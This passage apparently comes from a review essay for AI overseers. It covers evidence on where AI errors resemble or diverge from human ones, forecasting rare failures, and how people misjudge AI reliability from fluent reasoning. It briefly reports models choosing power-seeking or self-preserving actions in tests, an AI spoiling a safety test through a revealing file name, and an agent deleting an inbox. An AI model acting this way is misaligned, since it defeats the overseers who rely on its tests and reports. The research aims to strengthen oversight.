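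People averaged 71% overall. The kinds of scenario that people found hard were also hard for Gemma-4-12b, a small open model, with a correlation of 0.89 across categories. To find out why, Studdiford and Lupyan switched off some of the model's attention heads, components that carry information between words. Switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant content, such as stew in place of coffee, quickly made the model less like people. Switching off the heads that responded to abstract relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. The model's resemblance to people therefore depended on a form of pattern matching. It is plausible that people rely on the same thing, but this remains a guess because the same experiment can't be done on them.

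Schneier and Sanders list further resemblances, though the title of their essay stresses the differences. Models tend to give familiar answers, such as common place names, much as people give the first example that comes to mind. Some models also recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, as people do.

The strongest models in Studdiford and Lupyan's comparison resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, largely by avoiding mistakes that people make. Being right where people are wrong lowers any measure of resemblance, so low resemblance isn't necessarily a warning sign. An overseer would want to know whether people would also have got wrong the 10% or so of questions that these models missed.

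### The same answer by another route

A model can also give the same answer as a person for different reasons. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi describes an experiment in which 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources. Their ratings were often similar, but people justified theirs by referring to outside facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns of language. Quattrociocchi concludes that models merely correlate, whereas humans judge. The experiment can't establish this, because a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of how it reached a rating, and people's stated reasons aren't always reliable either.

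*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) gives firmer evidence because it could compare the stated reasons with the truth. It tested 19 models and 1,667 adults on telling real portraits from generated ones. By June 2026 the best models were as accurate as adults in their twenties and thirties. The models cited the sorts of visual clues that people cite, but the clues fit the model's verdict whether or not it was correct. Some models also favored one answer more heavily than any person did, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The explanations read like a careful human examiner's, so an overseer who read nothing else would have missed these differences.

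*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) traced a decade of models that describe images. Of the error types it tracked, only one was still significant in the newest models, which sometimes base a description on different parts of the picture than people do. This error also did the least to make a model's description differ from a person's. Progress thus removed the conspicuous errors and left one that is hard to see in the text. This result may not hold beyond image descriptions, but it is close to the pattern that would mislead overseers.

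### Whether any task is easy enough to be safe

How hard people find a task could still be a useful guide to where models fail, if models at least got the easy tasks right. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), using 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and practical jobs such as shortening the talks in a conference schedule. They used a survey of human expectations to estimate the percentage of people who would fail each item.

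The harder an item was for people, the less often models got it right. But with few exceptions, such as easy science questions for GPT-4, models made errors on even the easiest items. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail to add 3913 and 92. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on medium- and high-difficulty items. An overseer who assumed that models err as humans do would therefore have correctly expected more errors on harder items, but would have wrongly expected almost none on the easiest.

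Zhou and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions and please users were more accurate than the raw versions, but their successes matched less closely with what humans find easy. They also avoided fewer questions. Later models tended to give a plausible wrong answer where early ones produced something that was plainly not an answer.

These models are now old, and none of them used tools or long reasoning. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but handpicked examples cannot show how common the failures were.

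### Where jagged capability has moved

Some of the best-known gaps have since closed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review from July 2026, listed ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, as a lasting human advantage. People solved 62% of the puzzles they attempted, typically in about two minutes, while leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test appeared in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to that test. The physical world remains difficult for AI, and the same review cites a 12% success rate for robots on real household tasks.

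Capability remains uneven although these gaps have closed. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the remaining errors as local, because a model can answer one question correctly and a very similar one wrongly, and opaque, because users cannot easily tell in advance which answer will be wrong. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other kinds of unevenness, including cases where more reasoning makes a model less accurate.

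*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) had models list the items visible in an image. On 20 computer screens, GPT-6.1's default reasoning setting added about 19 errors per screen, roughly 16 of which were entries for things that were not there. The sample is small, and the increase could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 34 errors per screen. Still, a person who spent more time on such a list would be unlikely to add so many nonexistent items.

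*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on a network small enough to examine fully. The network had to predict the next state of a board, and doing this properly required adding some numbers and combining one of the sums with information from earlier boards. It learned to predict well overall, but its sums were accurate only in some cases, and the errors accounted for some of its failures. A person's success at the whole task would be good evidence that they could add. If large models learn in a similar way, which nobody has yet established, a model's success at a hard task is weaker evidence that it can do the easy steps involved.

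### Are the mistakes random and unannounced?

Schneier and Sanders wrote in January 2025 that AI mistakes differ from human ones in two ways: they come at seemingly random times without clustering around topics, and models are just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

The claim that AI errors are random has held up poorly. Zhou and colleagues had already found that errors increase with difficulty. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, errors were concentrated in questions that required reasoning with conditional probabilities or involved evolving scientific knowledge, and different models chose the same wrong answers on the hardest questions. This agrees with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which both found that models' errors become more alike as the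 models improve.

Models also repeat their own errors. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models to follow a winding path and report eight colors in order. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, even though a vast number of wrong sequences were possible.

Systematic errors can look random to a user who doesn't know the pattern behind them. The networks Geirhos and colleagues tested failed on the same pictures as one another, which were different from the pictures people got wrong. Schneier and Sanders were therefore probably right that many AI errors defy human expectations, but probably wrong that this is because the errors are random.

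The difference matters for how overseers catch errors. Schneier and Sanders's advice to ask a model the same question in several ways works best if the model's errors vary. *From Seeing to Reporting* tested a simpler version that raised an alarm when two attempts at clicking on a target disagreed. A second attempt by the same model caught 4 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors, while an attempt by a different model caught 14. So a different model is a better check than a repeat, though this advantage may shrink as models become more similar.

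Some failures vary from run to run. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of medical assessment (not Geirhos's paper with the same short title), ran twelve models three times each on automated assessment tasks. Several models performed perfectly on every run they finished but failed completely on at least one other. A person who had just done a task perfectly would rarely fail at it completely the next time.

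Models now differ greatly in whether they show signs of ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures a model's hallucination rate, which is the share of its not fully correct responses that were wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

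A model could get a low rate by refusing nearly everything, so it helps to look at correct answers too. The test's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From this score and the guessing rate, one can work out roughly how each model's answers divide:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 48 |
| Guessing rate | 11% | 50% |
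| Correct | 59% | 65% |
| Wrong | 5% | 17% |
| Declined or partial | 37% | 17% |
| Chance that a definite answer is wrong | 7% | 21% |

Opus 5.5 knows more than Carbon, but its definite answers are about three times as likely to be wrong. A user who takes confidence as a sign of knowledge, as is reasonable with a colleague, will do much better with Carbon. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, giving nearly as many wrong answers as correct ones. Schneier and Sanders's claim therefore fairly described most models in 2025, but it is no longer true of all of them.

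### Estimating how rare the strange failures are

None of these comparisons gives a rate for divergent cases. They use questions hard enough to produce plenty of errors, and most of those errors are ordinary wrong answers. Error consistency (κ) also becomes very noisy when errors are rare. If a person and a model each fail on 10 of 1,000 items, they would share 0.1 errors on average by chance. κ is −0.01 if they share no errors and 0.09 if they share one. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a meaningful comparison would need an enormous test.

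For a behavior that testers can name, Jones and colleagues' method can estimate how often the riskiest queries in a larger set will produce it, by extending a line through the riskiest test queries. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-riskiest produces the unwanted behavior once in 100 million answers and the riskiest once in 10,000. Moving from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% halves the number of zeros, from eight to four, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase in queries halves it again. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then produce the behavior once in 100 answers, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 10. Testers who never saw the behavior in their test could therefore predict that some queries in a larger set would elicit it regularly.

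A service can be dangerous even if no single query is likely to produce harmful behavior, because small probabilities add up. If each query i produces the behavior with probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing it at least once in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 queries that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, this is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments.

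In one set of misuse forecasts, which used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method also did far better than assuming normally distributed scores, which underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time. But across all the settings for the riskiest query, its forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50, measured on a logarithmic scale.

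Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions under different developer instructions. These forecasts were also accurate, but they concerned multiple-choice answers, which may not match what a model does when it can act freely. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while popular services receive billions a day. Because the line depends on only ten queries, an unlucky test set can change its slope.

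In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, a co-author of *The Persona Selection Model*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This suggests that how closely test queries match real ones matters a great deal for behavior that training is supposed to guarantee.

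This is a developer's summary of its own experience and gives no rates. It seems to conflict with the finding that narrow training on insecure code changed a model's behavior in unrelated conversations. Perhaps some traits spread and others do not, in which case overseers need to know which. An employer who sees a human assistant handle letters honestly will usually trust that person with invoices too, but an AI system trained to be honest with letters needs to be tested separately on invoices.

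## Experiments on how people predict where AI will fail

Someone who trusts an AI system with invoices because it handled letters well is using its performance on one task to predict its performance on another. Researchers can test such predictions by showing people how a system did on one task, asking how they expect it to do on another, and comparing their answers with how it does.

### What one answer leads people to expect

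Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*) used this approach to study the human generalization function, which describes how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on others. Respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 standard test tasks, on subjects from law to arithmetic, and the survey did not name any particular model.

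In a pilot survey with randomly paired questions, most respondents did not revise their estimates. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small and older language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used its predictions to select more such pairs over seven rounds. The resulting 18,972 examples heavily overrepresent questions that people consider related.

BERT learned to predict these revisions fairly well. Given one pair that changed most respondents' estimates and one that did not, it identified the first 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across 10,000 random pairs, it predicted that a revision was more likely after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%). It also predicted that a correct answer about a TV sitcom would hardly affect anyone's view of a model's arithmetic.

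Ignoring unrelated answers is sensible, but people may be wrong about which tasks are related. They seem to judge this by subject and difficulty, whereas the inbox failure probably depended on the session's length.

### Why a stronger model can do worse

Benchmarks usually measure a model's average success on a fixed set of questions. In practice, people decide which questions to give a model, and they decide partly by guessing what it can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's performance in use as

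Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not, and h(x | f) is the share of the model's work that consists of question x. Because h depends on what people believe about the model, a model that can answer more questions may still have a lower score.

Their example compares two models that can both do all arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user correctly concludes that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, but sees the stronger one solve advanced problems and trusts it with all mathematics. If the user has 100 questions of each kind, the results are:

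| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

The stronger model still gives twice as many right answers, so whether the user is worse off with it depends on how much harm wrong answers do. If a right answer does 1 unit of good and a wrong one does c units of harm, the weaker model's net benefit is 100 and the stronger model's is 200 − 100c. The weaker model is therefore better only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good (c > 1). This is often true of medical advice and nearly always true of safety assessments.

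To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict people's beliefs and compared them with the actual answers of eight models. If people believe with probability b that an answer will be right, the model scores b for a right answer and α(1 − b) for a wrong one, where α is the weight of wrong answers relative to right ones. They divided the total by the highest possible score. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on a model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

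| Model | Score at the 50% threshold | Score at the 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50% threshold and last at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. However, GPT-4's last place depends on a difference of about one percentage point in a sample of 500 question pairs, which may well be due to chance. That ranking also depends on BERT's predictions, because no one in the study decided where to use GPT-4.

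The scores better support a more modest conclusion, that the stronger model, GPT-4, made mistakes that were no easier to predict than Alpaca's. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers weigh so heavily that the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. This doubt was just under 40% for all eight models, so people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 60% chance of being right, about the same as they gave Alpaca's.

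Some questions the model got wrong were similar to ones it got right. After a description of players swapping positions in a soccer match, Llama-2 (70B) correctly said where Claire ended up but failed on an almost identical question about Alice. Respondents who saw the correct answer about Claire became more confident that the model would get Alice's position right, which would have been a reasonable inference about a person.

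### Human difficulty as a guide

Dreyfuss and Raux tested more directly whether people expect AI to find the same things hard as they do. They took 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test, from fourth grade to high school level, and measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. They also gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82% of them, while people averaged 67%, but whether it solved a problem had almost no relation to how hard people found it.

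Other participants then solved ten problems each. For each problem, 222 of them estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had answered correctly, and 911 estimated the chance that ChatGPT had. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty. For each additional percentage point of human difficulty, estimates fell by about 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 for ChatGPT.

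| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates for another person | 85% | 30% |
| People's actual success | 95% | 21% |
| Estimates for ChatGPT | 90% | 65% |
| ChatGPT's actual success | about 80% | about 80% |

Participants overestimated ChatGPT's success on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Their estimates explained 39% of the variation in people's success from problem to problem, but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's.

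ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, and even at the time, not every chatbot's success rate was unrelated to how hard humans found a task. For Bard, Google's chatbot of that period, success fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10 points of human difficulty. The lasting finding is that people relied on human difficulty when it was no help. The participants were also new to the technology, and only about a quarter of those in the main ChatGPT sample had ever used AI.

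In other cases, the questions humans find hard are a good guide to where AI will fail. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments and had human experts rate the difficulty of each question. The models were less accurate on questions the experts rated harder, but the models' own confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. An overseer would therefore have predicted the models' errors better from the experts' ratings than from the models' confidence.

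Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would eventually predict better, but would need many more observations. Safety reviewers cannot wait for enough rare failures to learn this way.

### A very able person or a consistent machine

Estimates for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply with difficulty as estimates for people, which might mean that participants gave less weight to how hard people find a problem when judging an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux also found signs that participants may instead have thought of ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, estimates for people fell by 0.35 points per point of difficulty, almost the same as estimates for ChatGPT. This comparison relies on only about 22 participants.

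*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that people's expectations of AI also differ in kind from their expectations of other people. In the study, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the real scores. The AI systems were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic.

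Without feedback, participants expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points on average, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Feedback reduced this gap, but after seeing the scores for 15 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues used a model like Dreyfuss and Raux's, but with a separate perceived ability for each topic, and estimated how strongly these perceived abilities were correlated. Participants learned that their partners were better at some topics than others. But they expected an AI system's abilities to be much more correlated across topics than a person's, although the real scores varied across topics in nearly the same way for both.

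Some of these results are evidence against human projection. When participants thought they had done badly on a set of questions, they lowered their estimates of how well another person would do but hardly changed their estimates for an AI. The two studies' results may differ because one used trivia and the other used school mathematics. Trivia requires retrieving facts, which people already expect computers to do well, while school mathematics has an obvious order of difficulty.

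People who see AI as a consistent machine may make much the same mistake as people who see it as an able person. Neither group will expect an isolated weakness in a system that otherwise does well. An engineer used to reliable software could make this mistake without thinking of the AI as humanlike.

### Presenting the system as a black box

Dreyfuss and Raux used a delegation experiment to try to isolate the effect of a humanlike appearance. Participants saw 60 mathematics problems, half marked blue and half green, and chose whether to give each one to a random person or to an AI. They then learned whether the chosen person or AI had solved it. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best strategy was to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI.

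One group worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group worked with a "black box", which the instructions described without referring to humans. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each color.

The theory predicts that someone who relies fully on human difficulty will not settle on using the AI for only one color. Having seen it beat people on the hard problems, this person concludes that it must be more able in general and hands over the easy problems too. Making the AI look less human should weaken this inference, and the results fit that prediction:

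| Final choice | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both colors (over-adoption) | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

This experiment comes closest to showing that humanlike presentation itself leads people to misjudge where an AI will fail. But the two groups had 59 and 58 people, so the difference in over-adoption amounts to about eleven people. This was also the second attempt. In the first, with groups of 150 and 159, over-adoption was also lower with the black box, but participants did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that many participants had misjudged which color was harder for people, so they ran the experiment again with labels saying "grade school" and "high school". Their explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the first results.

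The black-box presentation also made participants less optimistic about the AI from the start, which could have reduced over-adoption by itself. After adjusting for these initial expectations, Dreyfuss and Raux still found a difference of about 20 percentage points. Participants who thought the AI was good at hard problems also tended to think it was good at easy ones, but this link was weaker in the black-box group and had disappeared there by the end.

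Over-adoption lowered the expected score only slightly. With ten problems of each color, participants would solve 14.4 on average if they made the best choice and 13.2 if they used the AI for everything. They might have been more careful if mistakes had had more serious consequences.

Developers could easily remove an AI system's name and logo and present it as a black box, and this experiment gives some reason to try that as a way to help overseers. But participants mainly saw whether the AI had succeeded or failed on each problem, while someone who reviews an assistant's work reads pages of its humanlike prose. A plainer label may do little to offset the effect of that prose.

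### Reactions to strange mistakes

Researchers have also studied how seeing an AI fail affects people's trust in it. Dreyfuss and Raux showed participants ChatGPT's result on an easy or a hard problem, then asked them again to predict its performance on a different, difficult problem. As the ability model predicts, failing an easy problem lowered estimates more than failing a hard one, but the paper's figures imply a difference of only about 5 percentage points. Difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded, with a solved hard problem raising estimates by about 13 points more than a solved easy one.

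The effect was clearer in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the American parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so when it makes a mistake, it gives a sound answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, it might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

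Dreyfuss and Raux searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs like this, where users asked the same thing and received equally useless answers. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question that way. Five pairs met the criteria. Another 905 parents and expectant parents then each read three good answers followed by two bad ones. Of these, 451 read the more reasonable bad answers and 454 read the stranger ones.

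The strange answers reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. When participants were offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey. These were only about 15 and 6 people, but the groups did differ in behavior as well as opinion.

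All the mistakes came from the same chatbot, so the two groups should have judged its overall quality the same. Users rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful, which suggests that those who saw the strange mistakes lost too much trust.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find the same effect but did not. They showed each of 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. If a randomly drawn price was no higher than their bid, they paid that price and got the chance, so their best strategy was to bid what they thought it was worth.

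More failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between failures on simple diagrams, which averaged 23 cents, and failures on complex ones, which averaged 25. Given the uncertainty, the true difference could be anything from slightly below zero to about 3 cents, which is as much as the effect of two more failures, so the study rules out a large effect but not a moderate one.

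Failures on simple diagrams did reduce participants' general expectations of AI more than failures on complex ones. In a follow-up analysis, Anthis and colleagues also found that people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. Because they had not planned this analysis, it is only tentative evidence that people may project less as they become familiar with AI, which would be encouraging for professional overseers.

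Anthis and colleagues explain the main result by distinguishing a failure pattern's alignment (how well it matches what users expected) from its clarity (how certain users are of what the tool can and cannot do). A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it can do. In the experiment, the failures were either all on simple diagrams or all on complex ones, and participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, so even an unexpected pattern was easy to learn.

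The measure of reliance may also have hidden an effect. Someone who learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, which might leave the average bid unchanged. The unchanged average would then be a sign that people had learned the pattern, which is better than just trusting the tool less.

Divergent cases have little clarity because they are rare and may depend on something users never see, such as whether software has shortened the session record. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment closer to these conditions, in which failures would depend on an inconspicuous feature, such as an unusual character in a label. They expect such failures to reduce reliance more than failures that follow a merely surprising pattern. This seems likely once users notice the failures, but in ordinary use they may not.

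### People with relevant training

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public, and Kelly and colleagues called for tests with experts who regularly work with AI. Some evidence suggests that professional skill in a subject is not enough to keep people from misjudging AI. Dreyfuss and Raux cite an experiment in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. In another, radiologists who were given good AI predictions did not make more accurate diagnoses, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight. By their description, neither experiment tested whether a human template caused the misjudgments.

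In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) studied 20 participants, who were doctoral students in natural language processing and their friends. Each participant decided whether to use GPT-3.5 for a set of multiple-choice questions, read descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again.

After the lesson, 18 of the 20 participants were better at predicting when the model would fail. Those with graduate training in computer science improved by 11 percentage points on average, and the others by 20. But everyone saw the same questions twice and there was no control group, so part of the improvement may have come from having more time to think.

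The lesson also made participants worse at anticipating some failures. Their success rate rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied descriptions to questions that did not fit them. A list of known weaknesses may make overseers worse at spotting weaknesses that are not on it. The method also requires failures common enough to form a pattern, which overseers lack for failures they have never seen.

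Researchers who use language models in place of human subjects may have a similar problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that when a model's responses resemble people's in one experiment, researchers may expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would. It cites a review in which only one of 53 studies had compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with people's. The lack of such comparisons is consistent with the argument, but researchers might also skip them because they are expensive.

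### Mistakes people see and mistakes they miss

Together, the experiments suggest that people trust an AI too little after seeing it make a strange mistake, as parents did with Dewey, and too much when they haven't seen one. For example, people who had seen no mistakes on easy mathematics problems expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of them, when it solved about 80%. The evidence for excessive trust is somewhat stronger because it appears in several studies, while the bids for diagrams did not clearly show an overreaction to strange failures.

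A mistake probably has to look strange to have this effect. Kelly and colleagues showed participants the scores of AI systems that did about 3 points worse than the average participant, and the participants still rated these systems about as highly as themselves. They saw only the number of right answers, so they couldn't tell whether the errors were bizarre or ordinary. A reviewer who reads only summary scores could be too trusting for the same reason.

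Together, these errors can mislead an overseer about which systems to trust. Users may abandon a system that recommends baby food to someone shopping for a car seat, even though the mistake is harmless. A system that spoils a safety test by giving a file a revealing name keeps its good reputation if nobody notices. If developers mainly fix the mistakes that people complain about, they will remove the conspicuous ones first, and trust will rise faster than reliability. None of the experiments described here followed a system long enough to test this.

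How well these findings apply to safety reviewers is uncertain. The participants judged answers that were plainly right or wrong, and in most of the experiments they were told which. A reviewer usually has to find out whether an agent did anything wrong. The AI systems in the mathematics and diagram experiments also failed between 10% and 50% of the time, which gave participants many chances to learn, while a divergent case might occur once in 10,000 tasks.

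Unlike the participants, reviewers can also read logs, consult colleagues and deliberately look for failures, and they have more at stake than a bonus of a few cents. Most importantly, they can choose their own tests. The delegation experiment came closest to this, since participants learned about the AI only from the problems they gave it, but they were trying to earn money rather than find its weaknesses. A more relevant experiment would give professional testers a system with a hidden gap and a limited number of trials, vary only how human the system seems, and record which tests they choose.

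## Experiments on noticing errors in fluent text and readable reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which seems to make errors easier for a reviewer to find. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which written steps affected later ones.

### Following a model's written reasoning

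Levy and colleagues had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, write out their reasoning on 15 easy school mathematics problems, and split each text into sentences. To test whether one sentence affected a later one, they deleted the earlier one, kept the rest of the text before the later one, and had the model generate the later one again. They set the models to always give the same output for the same input, so that chance could not cause a difference. Another model rated how similar the old and new versions were. If the meaning had clearly changed, the deleted sentence counted as a cause.

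Eighty participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed the problem and the reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to pick the only one of the four that was a cause of the target sentence. As a hint, they saw how the target sentence would begin if that cause were missing.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Time spent on a question, scientific background and experience with AI made no noticeable difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time, according to the paper's main text. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% on Qwen-3's, which is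 slightly worse than guessing.

One of the problems is to work out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," depends on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting that earlier sentence changed what the model wrote next. A natural guess is that the target depends on an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 meters. All of these sentences are easy to understand, but readers go wrong about the connections between them, which they fill in from their experience of how people explain things. People mostly say "let me break this down" as filler, so readers skip over it.

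The example also shows that deleting one sentence at a time misses any source that has a duplicate. The 60 meters appears in the problem itself, so the model can still find the figure when a sentence repeating it is deleted. Some of the changes were also minor. In another question, "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" became a sentence beginning "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25", which is another way of doing the same sum. Participants who looked for where the model got its numbers were answering a reasonable question, but the test scored a different one.

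Levy and colleagues conclude that these models use language under very different rules from people. The study can't establish this because it has no human comparison. People might do just as badly at working out which sentences in a colleague's notes shaped the next one.

The models solved every problem correctly, so the study also does not show that people miss wrong answers. A reviewer can spot a multiplication mistake without knowing which earlier sentence led to it. The result is more relevant to explaining failures after they happen. Someone who reads an agent's reasoning to find out why it deleted an inbox may settle on the most plausible explanation and overlook the sentence that led to the deletion.

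Readers seem to repair ordinary answers similarly. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people grading fluent, well-structured responses tended to fill in gaps and explain away contradictions. But the study did not compare fluent answers with clumsy ones, so it can't show how much fluency contributed.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. The 301 participants each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct. The models were right between 50% and 63% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues also calculated each model's confidence using probabilities that participants did not see, which the model had assigned to possible answers.

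To compare the two, we can draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. A useful confidence score should be higher for the right answer. Random guessing would give the right answer the higher score 50% of the time.

| | Model's own confidence | People who read its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal probabilities therefore contained much information about their errors that the explanations did not convey to people. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging answers on it.

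In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and some answers came with no explanation. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right from wrong. Across the three models, people ranked the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. The effect on confidence probably has little to do with AI seeming human, since Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which people also found longer peer reviews more persuasive when the extra length added no information.

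In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues likewise found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was visibly inconsistent or the answer came with sources.

### Wording that expresses uncertainty

In the same experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models say they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". This wording strongly affected people's confidence, even when the wording did not match the model's own confidence. It could therefore mislead people, but it could also help them if it reflected the model's internal probabilities.

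Steyvers and colleagues simulated this remedy with their existing data. They kept only the cases where a participant happened to see "not sure" when the model's confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was medium, and "sure" when it was high. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

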